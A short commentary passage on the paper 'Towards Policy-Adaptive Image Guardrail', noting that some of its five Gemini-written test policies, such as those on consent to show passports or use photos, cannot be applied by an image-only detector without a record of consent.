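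A detector can't apply some rules from the picture alone, however well it interprets them. The supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* gives the wording of the five test policies, which Gemini wrote. One forbids showing a person's passport without their consent, and another forbids using someone's photographs "without their permission" in a fake profile. To apply either rule, a detector would need a record of consent as a third input.
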